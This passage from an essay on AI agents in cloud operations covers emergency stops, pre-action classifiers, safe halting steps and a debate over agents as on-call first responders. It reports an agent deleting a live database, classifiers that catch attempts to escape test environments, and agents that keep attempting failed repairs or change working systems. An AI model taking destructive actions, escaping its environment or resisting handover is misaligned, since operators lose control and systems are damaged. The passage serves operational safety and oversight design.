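Operators sometimes have to stop the agent itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is quick for a large computing system, but PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and someone has to notice the problem before giving the order. Stopping the model also doesn't cancel commands that the cloud provider has already accepted.

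An emergency stop therefore can't replace a check that runs before each action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a check for its model tests. When a classifier detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An operations team could do the same for a command that opens a port to every address.

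Stopping an agent halfway can cause an outage of its own. Suppose the agent moves the shop's database to a new server by stopping the old one, copying the data and starting the new one. If someone halts it after the copy, the shop has no running database. A safe halt takes several steps:

1. Block new commands from the agent and withdraw its temporary credentials.
2. Let any command already in progress finish, unless it is doing damage.
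3. Switch off the alarm that starts the agent, or a fresh copy will resume the work.
4. Use the change record to decide whether to complete the repair or undo it.

A separate program or a person has to carry out these steps, using credentials that the agent can't revoke. The operator should also practice stopping the agent at different points in a repair on a test system, and check each time that an engineer can recover the system.

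### Agents as first responders

In many companies, an engineer is on call at all hours to answer alarms. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that an agent should answer first. Companies set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore many weak signs of trouble. An agent could investigate thousands of small anomalies, close the false alarms, fix what it can and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea.

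Anthropic already uses an agent this way for failures in its testing and delivery systems. In an example from *Claude on call*, an engineer learned at 10 pm that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. The engineer asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. The example shows why people find the idea attractive, although Anthropic is describing its own product, and diagnosing missing tests is much less risky than changing a live database.

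Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane's post a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents but worries about the one they can't resolve. Tane assumes that an agent will then call a person. Hochstein expects that agents will at some point try a repair that makes things worse, and that people will get involved only after several failures. Those people would then face a problem already too hard for the agents, plus the effects of everything the agents had tried. They might even have to fight agents that keep making changes.

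This is a prediction, and Hochstein offers no example from cloud operations, but the test results make it believable. When Chen and colleagues let Stratus retry without undoing its failed attempts, it solved only one more problem than with a single attempt. In SREGym, Stratus made about twice as many repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, so a mistaken agent may be slow to give up and call someone.

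Tane's plan to investigate many more signals also carries a risk that Tane doesn't count, because the agent may respond to a false alarm by changing something that was working. If an agent responds to the 100 false alerts in the earlier calculation and makes an unnecessary change in 5% of cases, it adds five such changes, as many as the harmful changes the monitor was meant to detect.

Tane and Hochstein disagree less than they seem to. Tane wants most investigations to end in a pull request that a person accepts or rejects, and suggests starting with two weeks of read-only access. An agent that can only read and open pull requests can waste people's time, but it can't make one failed repair after another on a live system. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent that can act without approval, and Tane's plan allows that for some fixes.

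Operators who want such an agent can decide in advance when it must hand over to an engineer, instead of leaving that to the agent's judgment. For the shop, the rule might allow two failed repairs. After the second, a separate program would undo both, block further changes and call an engineer. The engineer would get the original alarm, the commands the agent tried, anything the program couldn't undo, and a list of who can now reach the database.
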